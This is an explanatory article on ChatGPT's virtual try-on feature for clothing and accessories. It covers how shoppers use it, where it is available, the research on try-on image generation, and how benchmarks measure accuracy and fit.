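# Virtual try-on for clothing and accessories in ChatGPT

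## What did OpenAI launch on 1 October 2026?

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI added virtual try-on for clothing and accessories to ChatGPT's shopping results. The user provides a photo of themselves and chooses an item, and OpenAI's image generator, ChatGPT Images, creates a picture of them wearing it. ChatGPT Images had reached version 2.5 three weeks earlier.

OpenAI's announcement in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) has four sentences on try-on, one on a new way to save products for later, and one on availability. Most of the practical detail comes from OpenAI's help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, and from journalists. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Adds Virtually Try On Clothing & Accessories*, reported the rollout on the afternoon of the announcement and remarked that Google had already done similar things many times.

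ChatGPT got its first basic shopping features in April 2025, according to *ChatGPT just borrowed one of Google Shopping's best tricks* (Oberoi, 2026). When a user seems to want to buy something, ChatGPT can respond with product listings that show a picture, some details, often a price, and the merchants that sell the item. OpenAI's own example is a request for help finding dog costumes. The user can then set a budget or ask for a comparison or alternatives. Try-on adds a picture of the item on the person who would wear it.

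OpenAI had recently moved away from Instant Checkout, its feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. On the help page, it tells shoppers to confirm the final price, available sizes and return policy with the merchant.

### Starting from a product listing

Suppose a shopper asks ChatGPT for a winter coat. Listings appear, with a "Try on" button on those for clothes and accessories. From there OpenAI gives three steps:

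1. Select the "Try on" button on a listing.
2. Take a selfie or upload one.
3. View the try-on image.

Oberoi tried this in Canada for the technology site Android Authority and published the results shortly after midnight, Eastern time, on 2 October. The process involved slightly more than OpenAI had listed. When Oberoi first tapped the button, a pop-up offered a choice between taking a selfie and picking one from the phone's gallery. ChatGPT then asked for a full-body image before making the picture.

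ChatGPT keeps the user's photo as a reference photo and can use it again, so the user doesn't have to upload one for each item. The user can replace or delete it in the settings.

OpenAI gives no waiting time specifically for try-on. According to its *Images in ChatGPT*, images in general may take a few minutes to generate, depending on how complex the request is, and the user can keep using ChatGPT in the meantime.

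OpenAI also doesn't define "accessory". The word could cover sunglasses, handbags, shoes and jewellery, but the help page has no list of categories. Shoppers can tell whether an item is included by looking for the button on its listing.

### Starting from a picture or a link

Users can also try on an item without a product listing by uploading a picture of the garment or accessory in a conversation and asking ChatGPT to show how it could look on them. The picture can be a screenshot, according to Deccan Chronicle's *ChatGPT Can Now Virtually Try Clothes on You Before You Buy* (2026), so a shopper can use an image of a jacket from a shop's website or a social media post.

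OpenAI describes this route in one sentence, without steps, and doesn't say where the user's photo comes from. Someone with a saved reference photo may not need to do anything more, but a new user would presumably have to add a photo of themselves to the conversation with the picture of the jacket.

Oberoi also tried two things that go beyond OpenAI's instructions for try-on. In the first, Oberoi pasted in a link to an overcoat instead of a picture, and ChatGPT showed the overcoat on Oberoi. ChatGPT presumably has to get a usable product picture from the linked page, and one test with one coat from one shop is not enough to tell how often it can.

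In the other test, Oberoi uploaded a photo of an outfit and asked for similar products to buy, along with a try-on. ChatGPT supplied both. In the overcoat test, the try-on had shown the exact item behind the link. This time ChatGPT first searched for products that resembled the clothes in the photo, and the try-on showed those recommendations. A shopper who uploads a photo of a designer dress and asks for something similar may therefore see themselves in a different dress that they can buy.

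Press accounts say a user can also start by asking ChatGPT to suggest a style and find products to match, or by uploading a picture of a celebrity and asking it to find the clothes. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Introduces Virtual Try-On Feature To See How Clothes Look On You* (2026) credits the outlet Digit for this, and neither that paper nor Deccan Chronicle describes a test of it. However, uploading a celebrity picture is close to what Oberoi did successfully with the outfit photo.

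Oberoi thinks this mixture of searching and previewing is the feature's main strength, ahead of the dressing-room function alone. There is a good case for that view, because the button works only on items ChatGPT lists, while uploads and links let shoppers start with something they already like, from anywhere, and finish with something on sale.

### Which photo does the user need?

Accounts differ on which photos the user needs to upload. OpenAI asks for a selfie in both its release notes and its help page. Deccan Chronicle and Free Press Journal write that the user uploads a selfie or a full-body photo. Oberoi was asked for both, one after the other.

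Of these, Oberoi's is the only description by someone who reports going through the screens, so it is the best evidence of what the app requested at launch. It is also one person's experience in one country, and OpenAI may have changed the sequence since. The likeliest explanation is a dull one: OpenAI shortened its instructions, and "selfie" stands for whatever photos of yourself the app wants. (A full-length picture in a mirror is a selfie too.)

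A head-and-shoulders selfie shows the user's face and perhaps the top of a shirt, but not their hips or legs. If it is the only photo available, the generator has to make up the user's lower body to show them in trousers. Shoppers who care how something looks on their own build would do better to supply a full-body photo, even if the app would accept less. OpenAI warns that the image still does not guarantee fit or size.

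### Who can use it, and where?

OpenAI says the new shopping features are available "in ChatGPT on mobile and web". Schwartz reported the same on launch day, and Oberoi reported that try-on and the saving feature were both available on each. The features are not limited to phones, although some press descriptions could suggest otherwise by placing saved products in a library "in the app". It is unclear whether the features are also available in ChatGPT's desktop app for Mac and Windows, which OpenAI often names separately in its release notes but does not mention here.

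Free Press Journal reported a worldwide rollout, but OpenAI has not published a list of countries where try-on is or isn't available. Oberoi confirmed by testing that it was available in Canada, but only presumed that users in the United States had it too.

OpenAI has likewise published no limit by plan or by age for try-on, and no maximum number of try-on images. How much to read into this silence is a fair question. The neighbouring entries in the release notes help a little, because OpenAI usually states a restriction where it has one:

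| Feature | Date of entry (2026) | Availability as OpenAI states it |
|---|---|---|
| Flashcards | 22 September | Mobile and web, all ChatGPT plans |
| Dots (always-on agents) | 29 September | Eligible Pro and Business Premium users aged 18 and older; Pro access excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
| Virtual try-on and Favorites | 1 October | Mobile and web |
| Finances (expansion) | 2 October | Free and Go users in the United States |

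An entry with no country, plan or age limit therefore suggests a broad release but doesn't confirm one. OpenAI specified "all ChatGPT plans" for the flashcards but not for try-on.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced that version of the image generator for users on every tier, including the free one, so the generator itself should not limit who can use try-on. A free user who sees the button can probably use it.

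Some of ChatGPT's general rules may still restrict try-on. According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, an image uploaded to a chat can be at most 20 MB. OpenAI also limits how often users can upload files, but gives no figure on that page. OpenAI says that a parent who has linked a teenager's account to their own may be able to control whether the teenager can create or edit images. This control would presumably cover try-on, since ChatGPT Images makes the try-on images, but OpenAI does not say so.

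### Favorites, Library and Space

The other part of the launch was a way to save products. Selecting a product's bookmark icon adds it to a list called Favorites, and selecting the icon again removes it. Users can also create folders, for instance one for a wedding and one for work clothes. On the web, they can choose a folder when saving a product and move it to another folder later. Users can bookmark places the same way.

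Favorites and folders are in ChatGPT's Library, which also holds files a user has uploaded or created. Try-on images go by default under a separate heading, Images, where OpenAI says ChatGPT automatically saves all the images a user creates. Free Press Journal reports that saved products appear alongside the try-on images so that shoppers can compare them. OpenAI's help pages don't describe such a view, but according to them a user can add generated images to Favorites, which would put them with the bookmarked products.

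For many paying users, Space has replaced the Library. OpenAI introduced Space, an area for shared pages, files and projects, on 29 September, two days before the try-on launch, and began replacing the Library with it on eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts. Some customers therefore had no Library in their sidebar when OpenAI told them to save their finds there. On 20 November, OpenAI extended Space to Plus subscribers aged 18 and older worldwide, according to a later edition of its release notes, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026). Free and Go users still have the Library.

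People with Space can find their saved files on the web by opening Space and selecting "All" and then "Your items". OpenAI does not say whether bookmarked products are there too. Its November note describes Space as the new home for "pages, slides, images, and uploaded files", a list that does not include products. The products have probably moved too, but OpenAI's shopping help page still directs shoppers to the Library, so a Plus subscriber who bookmarked a coat in October may have to search for it.

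## How does ChatGPT put a garment on a person in a photo?

OpenAI says little about how ChatGPT Images combines a photo of the user with a picture of the item. But researchers have published methods for the same task for most of a decade, and their work shows what a generator must get right and where mistakes tend to come from.

### What should change and what should stay

*Controllable Clothing* (2026), a research report on try-on, defines the task as working out how a garment would look on a person, given a picture of each. The generator should replace the clothing but keep the person's face, body, pose and background. It should carry over the cut, colour and any print from the garment's picture.

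Suppose someone in a grey hoodie tries on a sleeveless dress with small white flowers. The generator has to replace the hoodie's sleeves with bare arms. Neither picture shows those arms, so it makes up plausible ones. It also has to bend the pattern around the waist without changing the size or spacing of the flowers, and leave the person's hair hanging in front of the dress. The pictures show how the flowers and hair should look.

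A generator that closely copies the product picture of a floral dress gets the flowers right, but the dress may look like a paper cut-out. Redrawing the dress freely produces convincing folds but often changes the flowers. *Controllable Clothing* explains that other techniques for placing details in a picture don't carry over directly because the position of each garment detail depends on the person's pose and the garment's fit, and so isn't known in advance. For example, a logo on a T-shirt moves when the wearer raises an arm and is partly hidden when the wearer turns.

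Accessories such as sunglasses are easier than clothing in some ways, since they don't crease. They are also harder in others. A product picture of sunglasses on a white background doesn't show their size, so the generator has to estimate how much of the face they should cover.

### Training without the right photos

The examples that would most directly train a network for this are rare. Each would need a photo of a person in, say, a hoodie, a picture of a dress, and a photo of the same person in the same pose wearing the dress. But people move when they change clothes, and even in a studio their hands and hair shift between shots.

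Online shops do publish something close. For many garments they have a picture of the item alone and a photo of a model wearing it. Researchers can train on those pairs as follows:

1. They take the photo of the model, in a striped shirt for instance, and blank out the shirt. The blank area is the mask.
2. They give the network the masked photo and the shop's picture of the same shirt.
3. The network fills in the blank area.
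4. Software compares the result with the original photo and adjusts the network to make the difference smaller.

During training, the original photo is the correct answer, so the person in it never has to change clothes. When a shopper uses the trained network, software masks what the shopper is wearing and gives the network a picture of a different garment. *Controllable Clothing* calls this in-painting, the general term for filling in a missing part of a picture.

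If the mask followed the outline of the striped shirt exactly, the network could learn the shirt's shape from the hole and ignore the product picture. Training would appear to go well, but a shopper in a long-sleeved hoodie who asked for a T-shirt would get one with long sleeves. Researchers therefore blank out more than the garment, often the whole torso and both arms, and give the network a sketch of the pose or a map of the body's surface to replace some of the lost information.

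A wide mask also removes things the shopper would like to keep, such as a watch or a forearm tattoo. It also hides the outline of the body, although if the shopper is wearing a baggy hoodie, the original photo doesn't show that outline and no method can recover it from the photo.

### Bending the garment to the body

Han and colleagues (2018) gave the task its usual nickname with *VITON*, short for "virtual try-on network". They trained their system on about 14,000 pairs of images, each a photo of a woman and a picture of the top she was wearing. *ModaFlow* (2026), a later try-on paper, describes VITON as an early two-stage method.

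In the first stage, a network received the person's pose, face and hair, a blurred outline of the body, and the product picture. It produced a rough image of the person in the new top and a mask showing where the top should go. The rough image got the general shape and colour right but lost most of the print.

The second stage put the print back. Software bent the product picture to match the mask, using a smooth deformation called a thin-plate spline. The effect is much as if someone had printed the top on a rubber sheet and pinned the sheet to the body. Another network then decided, pixel by pixel, how to mix the bent picture with the rough one:

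final pixel = α × bent garment + (1 − α) × rough image

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. In the middle of a printed logo it should be close to 1, so that the real print shows. Where a hand crosses the chest it should be close to 0, or the logo would cover the hand.

Bending the product picture keeps its actual pixels in the final image. But this method can only stretch the picture, so it can't show the side of a jacket that the shop didn't photograph or add the creases that form when the wearer sits down. The bent picture may also fail to cover the whole area where the garment should be.

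Such gaps became more noticeable as the pictures got bigger. VITON produced images of 256 by 192 pixels, about the size of a thumbnail. *VITON-HD* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2021) increased this to 1,024 by 768, or 16 times as many pixels. Its generator used a map of where the bent garment and the body didn't line up, and processed those areas separately from the rest.

TryOnGAN, from the same year, did not bend the garment. Its generator was a variant of StyleGAN, a network trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. According to *ModaFlow*, TryOnGAN converted both the person and the clothing into StyleGAN's internal codes and then manipulated those codes. *ModaFlow* describes the results as very coherent "within the StyleGAN's learned manifold", meaning among the kinds of picture StyleGAN had learned to make. TryOnGAN would presumably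 make an unusual garment look more ordinary.

### Removing noise instead

Most research on try-on then turned to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out the standard training method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach and colleagues (2022) greatly reduced the computation required by first compressing each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and removing noise from that.

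For training, software takes the latent of a real photo and adds random noise to it:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

- z₀ is the latent of the clean photo.
- ε (epsilon) is the noise, a grid of the same size filled with random numbers that average 0 and have a variance of 1.
- t is the step, often from 1 to 1,000. Later steps are noisier.
- aₜ sets how much of the photo remains at step t. It falls from almost 1 to almost 0.
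- zₜ is the resulting noisy latent.

The network sees zₜ and has to estimate which noise went into it. Training reduces this error:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

- ε̂ (the epsilon with a hat) is the network's estimate of the noise.
- c is everything else the network gets to see. For try-on, that typically means the masked photo, the mask and the picture of the garment, often with a pose map.
- ‖ ‖² means: take the difference at every point of the grid, square it and add up the results.
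- E means the average over many photos, steps and random draws of noise.
- L is the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller.

For example, a number in the latent might have a clean value of 0.8. At a step where aₜ is 0.25, with noise of −1, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−1), or about −0.47. If the network estimates the noise as −0.9, the error adds only 0.01 to the loss, but solving for the clean value with that estimate gives 0.63 instead of 0.8. A small error in the noise estimate becomes a larger error in the picture, particularly when there is a lot of noise, so diffusion models usually work in many small steps.

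To make a try-on image, the generator starts from pure noise. At each step, it estimates the noise and removes some of it. The garment's picture is part of c at every step, so it influences everything from the coat's outline to its buttons. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

Diffusion models don't need to bend the product picture, but they do need a way to copy its details. TryOnDiffusion, which Zhu and colleagues at Google and the University of Washington published in 2023, used two networks side by side, one for the garment and one for the person, connected by a mechanism called attention. For each place on the person, attention computes how relevant each place in the garment's picture is, and passes on information accordingly. The left side of the chest can draw on the part of the product picture with the logo, wherever that is. Zhu and colleagues trained on 4 million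 pairs of photos, each showing the same person in the same garment in two poses. They worked on pixels instead of latents, starting with small images and enlarging them in stages to 1,024 by 1,024.

Other groups started from latent diffusion models that could already draw almost anything. According to *ModaFlow*, StableVITON added attention layers that learn which part of the garment corresponds to which part of the person. OOTDiffusion fed the garment's features directly into the layers of the diffusion model. It also adapted classifier-free guidance, in which the network estimates the noise both with and without the garment's picture, and the generator exaggerates the difference. A larger exaggeration makes the image follow the garment more closely, but too much tends to make pictures look harsh.

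IDM-VTON (Choi, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) gives the generator several descriptions of the same garment. One network supplies its general character, another supplies its fine detail, and a caption adds a description such as "short-sleeved round-neck T-shirt". CatVTON (Chong and colleagues, 2024) simply joins the garment's picture and the masked photo side by side into one wide picture, and has an existing diffusion model fill in the masked area. It uses no caption or pose map, and its training adjusted fewer than 50 million of the model's 899 million parameters.

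CatVTON is therefore an exception to *Controllable Clothing*'s statement that every such diffusion model passes information from a static network to a second one that removes the noise. It is also the most instructive of these systems for understanding ChatGPT, because a general image model that needs so little extra training to put clothes on people in photos must already have most of the skill.

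### How small lettering gets lost

Compression saves a great deal of computing, and it costs detail. A common setup shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and stores four numbers at each position, the four "channels" of the latent. For a picture of 1,024 by 768 pixels, the arithmetic is:

| | Full picture | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1,024 × 768 pixels | 128 × 96 positions |
| Numbers at each point | 3 (red, green, blue) | 4 |
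| Numbers for one 8 × 8 block | 192 | 4 |
| Numbers in total | 2,359,296 | 49,152 |

The latent has one number for every 48 in the picture. That is plenty for a plain wall or a black coat, because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same.

Suppose the picture shows a whole person, 170 cm tall and 900 pixels high, which gives about 5 pixels per centimetre. An eight-letter brand name on the chest, in letters 1.5 cm high and 1 cm wide, is then about 8 pixels high and 42 pixels wide. In the latent, the whole word takes up one row of five or six positions, or some 20 to 24 numbers, so letters have to share positions. The decoder has learned from training what lettering on a shirt usually looks like, so it may well draw crisp, evenly spaced lettering that doesn't match the original.

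This calculation slightly overstates the loss, because the encoder also uses pixels from outside each block and can spread information over neighbouring positions. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also store more, with 16 channels instead of 4, which reduces the compression from 48-fold to 12-fold. A slogan in letters 10 cm high would stay legible at either level of compression.

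Training adds to the problem. Text is a tiny part of a picture, so a diffusion model learns the patterns that cover more of the pixels. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, who runs Lesan AI, explained this in an interview quoted in TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. In the example above, the brand name takes up about one two-thousandth of the latent, so a network could get it wrong every time with hardly any effect on its loss.

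Faces lose detail in the same way. In the full-length photo, an eye 3 cm wide covers about two positions. A photo of just the upper body would give both the eye and the brand name about four and a half times as many positions, but a full-length photo better shows shoppers how trousers or a long coat would look.

As the title of TechCrunch's article suggests, OpenAI's generator had become good at lettering by April 2026, when Images 2.0 came out. But someone who asks for a poster types the words into the prompt, while in try-on the generator has to copy them from a product picture. It might "correct" an oddly spelled brand name to a more usual spelling. Shoppers who care about a print can compare it with the merchant's picture.

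### Fewer masks and more instructions

*ModaFlow* uses flow matching, a newer family of methods closely related to diffusion. In a common version, software mixes the photo z₀ and the noise ε along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the photo to the noise, and the generator follows that direction backwards. Straighter paths can let the generator finish in fewer steps, so shoppers wait less.

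Some researchers have eliminated the mask. Ge and colleagues (2021) showed one way to do this before diffusion models became dominant. They used an existing try-on system to make fake photos of people in garments they weren't wearing. They then gave a new network each fake photo and a picture of the garment the person had really worn, and trained it to reproduce the real photo. The existing system's flaws appear only in the input, since the target is always a real photo. The new network learns to replace one garment with another without needing a masked area to fill in.

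OmniTry, which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, applies mask-free try-on to anything wearable, including jewellery and other accessories. Matching pairs of pictures are especially scarce for accessories, so the researchers first used ordinary photos of people wearing them to teach the model where an earring or a hat belongs. They then used a smaller set of pairs to teach it to copy the look of a particular item.

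*Controllable Clothing* addresses a different weakness. It says existing models can't meaningfully control a garment's fit or style, although people might want to style it as they would in real life. A shirt can be worn untucked or tucked in, and a picture of the shirt alone doesn't show which. The paper explores giving the model extra information about how the person wears the garment.

General image editors offer another way to get that kind of control, because they take a written instruction along with one or more pictures. They are trained on many kinds of edits, and try-on is another kind. For example, a user can provide pictures of a person and a jacket and ask to see the person wearing the jacket with the sleeves rolled up. No one has to draw a mask or supply a pose map.

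The programmer Simon Willison tested Images 2.5 with this kind of edit, though not on clothing. He gave it a line chart and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. The generator returned a chart with a readable title and axes, and a raccoon in glasses and a lab coat in the foreground. A one-sentence request was enough, and the generator positioned the raccoon without being told where to put it.

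The drawback is that an editor that works without a mask may redraw the entire picture, including the person's face. With a mask, software can paste the original pixels of the face and background back in afterwards. ChatGPT's ordinary image editor lets users select an area to change, but OpenAI warns that edits may extend beyond it.

### What kind of model is ChatGPT Images?

OpenAI used to disclose more about how ChatGPT generates images. In March 2025, it described the image generator built into GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT" (OpenAI, 2025). It contrasted this with DALL·E, its earlier diffusion model.

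An autoregressive model produces a picture as a sequence, predicting each piece from the pieces before it, as a chatbot writes a sentence word by word. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the image generator could take images as inputs and transform them using everything GPT-4o had learned. This helps with try-on because a model trained on text about clothes may place a wrap dress's tie at the side even if the product picture hides the knot.

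*GPT-ImgEval* (2025), an outside study of the same generator, trained a classifier to distinguish between images from different kinds of generator and ran it on GPT-4o's images. The results suggested that GPT-4o still uses diffusion, combining an autoregressive model with a diffusion-based component that draws the final picture. This is an inference from the output, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

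OpenAI has since disclosed less about its image models. When it launched Images 2.0 in April 2026, it declined to say at a press briefing what kind of model was behind it, TechCrunch reported. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the next version, doesn't name the type of model either. The most reasonable guess is that ChatGPT Images still descends from the GPT-4o design, but OpenAI could have replaced it.

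The rest of the try-on process involves more guesswork:

| Part of the process | What OpenAI says | What published systems suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Public internet data, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers | Many shop photos of garments and models, perhaps including pairs prepared for try-on |
| Removing the old clothes | In ordinary edits, users can select an area or just describe the change | Probably no mask, or one that software makes automatically |
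| The instruction | The user presses "Try on" | Probably a written prompt that ChatGPT sends along with the two pictures |
| Compression | Nothing about its method | Some form of it, so small prints and distant faces are at risk |
| Body measurements | No request for any in its try-on instructions | The generator judges the body from the photo |

The row on masks matters most to a user because if ChatGPT redraws the whole picture, as seems likely, the face and figure in a try-on image may not exactly match the reference photo. How closely they match depends on how well the model preserves a person's appearance.

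### What Images 2.5 changed

Oberoi reported that try-on used Images 2.5 at launch, and Deccan Chronicle cited OpenAI as saying that the new shopping features build on that version. OpenAI says Images 2.5 is better at preserving people, among other improvements.

According to OpenAI, the new version keeps the subjects of users' photos more recognisable and is better at changing only what the user has asked to change, even against a complicated background. It also follows instructions more reliably over several rounds of editing. Every try-on depends on the first two improvements, while the third matters when a shopper asks for further changes, such as the same coat in green and then with boots. If the generator redraws the picture each time, small errors can accumulate, and by the fifth request the person in the picture may no longer look like the shopper. OpenAI says that earlier changes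 are now more likely to stay consistent, and that quality doesn't degrade over time.

The announcement supports these claims with videos of successive edits and praise from customers with early access. The head of product at Higgsfield AI, one of those customers, was most impressed by how well the model preserves what should not change. However, the announcement includes no measurements of likeness, and vendors rarely publish their worst results.

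Axios, which had access before the launch, reported in *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* that Images 2.5 did a much better job than its predecessor of preserving the likeness of people and pets. The tests it describes are only indirectly relevant to virtual try-on. The reporter turned a photo of a cat into a film noir detective and a Renaissance portrait, among other things, and had ChatGPT design a logo.

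The test closest to try-on involved a tattoo. The reporter uploaded a picture of a friend's tattooed arm with a description of what she wanted added, and ChatGPT returned four designs, each shown next to the existing tattoo. The friend asked for some parts to be lighter and circled a spot she wanted to change. ChatGPT revised the designs and, at her request, combined them into a compromise. This is good evidence that the model can put something new on a particular body and then adjust it. It is little evidence that the model can keep a person's face the same when it changes their clothes, since Axios doesn't describe a test with a face. The tattoo also didn't have to match a real product, whereas a try-on image of a coat should show that exact coat.

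OpenAI also cut the generator's time per image by up to 50% compared with Images 2.0. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026) gives a higher figure for one version of the model, two to four times the speed.

That version is Flare, one of two that OpenAI offers to developers. OpenAI's developer guide recommends the other, Sunburst, "where editing precision matters most" and Flare for fast everyday work. For try-on, the choice is close because a shopper looking through twenty jackets would want speed, but reproducing fine stripes and keeping a face recognisable require precision.

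OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether ChatGPT uses Flare or Sunburst. SiliconANGLE reports that Flare is the default in the app, but it may have misread OpenAI's post, which calls Flare the default choice for most applications that developers build. In *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user says that ChatGPT normally uses Flare and switches to Sunburst for complicated requests, but prefaces this with "AFAIK" and gives no source.

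Another observation in the thread is more useful because the user describes what happened on screen. When ChatGPT was set to reason before answering, it sometimes made an image, labelled it a preview, and then replaced it with a retouched version. The user found that the second version lost about as much nuance as it gained. This didn't seem to happen in the "instant" setting. If ChatGPT treats try-on images the same way, the shopper's face goes through the generator twice and could change each time. Nobody in the thread had tested this, because OpenAI launched try-on some weeks later.

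### Does version 2.6 make the try-on images now?

Try-on probably now uses Images 2.6, but OpenAI hasn't said so. OpenAI released that version on 4 November 2026, five weeks after try-on. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced it for both ChatGPT and developers, and said that users can keep "characters, products, and brand details consistent" as they edit. In early December, the help page on shopping still said only that OpenAI creates try-ons "with ChatGPT Images", without naming a version. OpenAI may never need to change that wording, because it is correct whichever version is running.

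The feature seems more likely to use 2.6 than an older model, because OpenAI normally wants its newest generator in ChatGPT and maintaining an old one for a single button would be a nuisance. But a company might keep a feature on a model it has already checked for that purpose, particularly if the feature redraws customers' bodies.

If 2.6 has taken over, shoppers should notice the speed first. OpenAI says it generates images 50% faster than before. The 30 seconds in the earlier example would become 20 if "50% faster" refers to the rate, or 15 if it means half the time. Developers who set the quality to low can get an image from the new Flare in as little as six seconds, but low quality would be a poor choice for try-on, given what happens to small details.

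A downloaded try-on image may contain a clue to which model version made it. OpenAI attaches information about an image's origin to the files its generator produces, in an industry format called C2PA. In the forum thread, one subscriber asked Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to use Images 2.5, but the software field in the resulting file read "gpt-image", version 2.0. Either Codex was still using the old model or the label was out of date, so the label on a try-on image could also be wrong.

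## How accurate are the pictures, and can they show whether a garment will fit?

OpenAI warns users that try-on images "may not represent the product or your appearance exactly" and don't guarantee fit or size. In a picture of a shopper wearing a green wool coat, for example, the person may not quite look like the shopper, or the coat may differ from the one on sale. Even if both are accurate, the medium the shopper orders may not close over their hips.

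Researchers have tested likeness and garment detail quite a lot, though apparently not with the versions of ChatGPT Images that have run the feature. They have tested fit much less, partly because a single photo doesn't show enough to determine it.

### What the usual scores compare

Try-on papers usually report four scores (SSIM, LPIPS, FID and KID) from two kinds of test. *Oxygen-TryOn* (2026), a report by the Chinese retailer JD on its own try-on model, runs both tests. In a paired test, much as in training, the generator puts a fashion model's own shirt back on her, and software compares the result with the original photo. In an unpaired test, she gets a different shirt. There is no photo of her in that shirt, so the software compares the whole batch of generated pictures with a batch of real photos.

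SSIM and LPIPS need the original photo:

- SSIM (structural similarity) compares two pictures patch by patch: SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k)). Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is how much the brightness varies within it, and σ₁₂ is how closely the two patches vary together. The constants c and k prevent division by almost zero. Identical pictures get 1.
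- LPIPS runs both pictures through a neural network that has learned to recognise images, and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. Identical pictures get 0.

FID and KID compare batches, so they work in either kind of test:

- FID takes similar network features for every picture and reduces each batch to a mean m and a covariance matrix C: FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½). Tr means the sum of the matrix's diagonal. Lower is better.
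- KID also compares features, but asks how similar pictures are within each batch and across the two batches. Unlike FID, it doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve. Lower is better here too.

None of these scores takes size into account. The generator gets a picture of a shirt but not its size, and the real photos come mostly from shops, where the clothes fit the people modelling them. A generator that draws every shirt fitting nicely will therefore score well. If it correctly drew a shirt pulling at the buttons, its pictures would look less like the shop photos, and its FID would probably get worse.

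In *FitVTON*, Ning, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a try-on model specifically to show fit. It had the worst FID of the five models they compared on VITON-HD, a standard set of shop photos. But when people were shown a real photo of someone in a garment and asked which generated picture best matched its fit, they chose its pictures most often.

*VTEdit-Bench* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that FID and KID mislead when a model copies its input. Its test compares the generated images with photos of the people before the try-on, so a generator that returned each photo unchanged would get a nearly perfect FID without adding any clothing.

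Human ratings avoid this problem, but they are less consistent. In *VTONQA*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 volunteers rate 8,132 pictures from 11 try-on systems, and argue that the standard scores often match human judgement poorly. When the researchers split the volunteers into random halves, the correlation between the two halves' rankings was only about 0.75. One of the three things the volunteers rated was "clothing fit", but the researchers defined this as whether the person is wearing the garment correctly and completely, so a coat that is two sizes too small in real life could still get full marks.

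### How well do general image editors do?

Researchers now often have an AI model grade each picture. *Tstars-Tryon 1.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Alibaba, whose Taobao shopping app uses the try-on model presented in the paper. The test has 1,780 samples with clothes, shoes, bags and hats, and more than 40% of the photos of people have very complex backgrounds. The grader scores the person (face, pose and body shape), the garment, the background and physical plausibility, each from 1 to 10. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 10, 10, 10 and 4 give about 8.0 instead of 8.5.

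They included two OpenAI models, GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2. The latter is the developers' version of Images 2.0, the predecessor of 2.5. JD's researchers later ran the single-garment test again:

| Model | Person | Garment | Overall | Overall in JD's rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatVTON (specialised) | 9.34 | 4.01 | 6.66 | – |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 9.38 | 8.56 | 8.89 | – |
| GPT-Image-2 | 9.60 | 8.79 | 9.20 | 8.34 |
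| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 9.86 | 8.60 | 9.23 | 8.04 |
| Seedream 5 Lite (ByteDance) | 9.85 | 8.64 | 9.30 | 8.77 |
| Tstars-Tryon (Alibaba) | 9.89 | 8.83 | 9.37 | – |
| Oxygen-TryOn (JD) | – | – | – | 9.36 |

CatVTON, the small specialised model from 2024, left people largely unchanged but often got the garment wrong. The general editors did well on both, and GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.04 points below Alibaba's own model on garments.

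The last column is a good reason not to take small gaps seriously. JD's researchers used Alibaba's own grading scripts and still got much lower scores, possibly because Google had changed the Gemini model that does the grading. GPT-Image-2 also went from slightly behind Nano Banana Pro in the first run to ahead of it in the second. Each retailer's own model came first in that retailer's paper.

The averages also leave out the cases where OpenAI's model, GPT-Image-2, returned no picture. This happened in 107 single-garment cases and 134 multi-garment cases, and Chen and colleagues attribute it to platform restrictions. If the test included only single-garment and multi-garment cases, about one in seven produced no picture. Chen and colleagues don't describe what triggered the restrictions, so it's hard to tell how often an ordinary shopper would run into them.

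Alibaba's researchers also asked people to compare pictures from Alibaba's model with pictures from GPT-Image-2. People preferred Alibaba's picture in 41.9% of cases and GPT-Image-2's in 15.5%, and called the rest a tie. Alibaba's model won 36.4% of the comparisons with one garment and half of those with five. ChatGPT's button starts from one listing, so the single-garment comparison is closer to what its users do.

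JD's researchers built another test from 1,000 real-world samples, and counted a result as usable if it scored more than 3 out of 5 for each of the person, the item and the aesthetics. When the item came from a product picture, 80% of GPT-Image-2's results were usable, so about one try-on in five would have needed redoing. The figure for JD's model was 87%. But GPT-Image-2's average score for the item was 2.96, which is hard to reconcile with at least 80% of its pictures scoring more than 3. It would be impossible if the scores were whole numbers. If they were fractional, most of the usable pictures must have barely passed, so the 80% may be generous.

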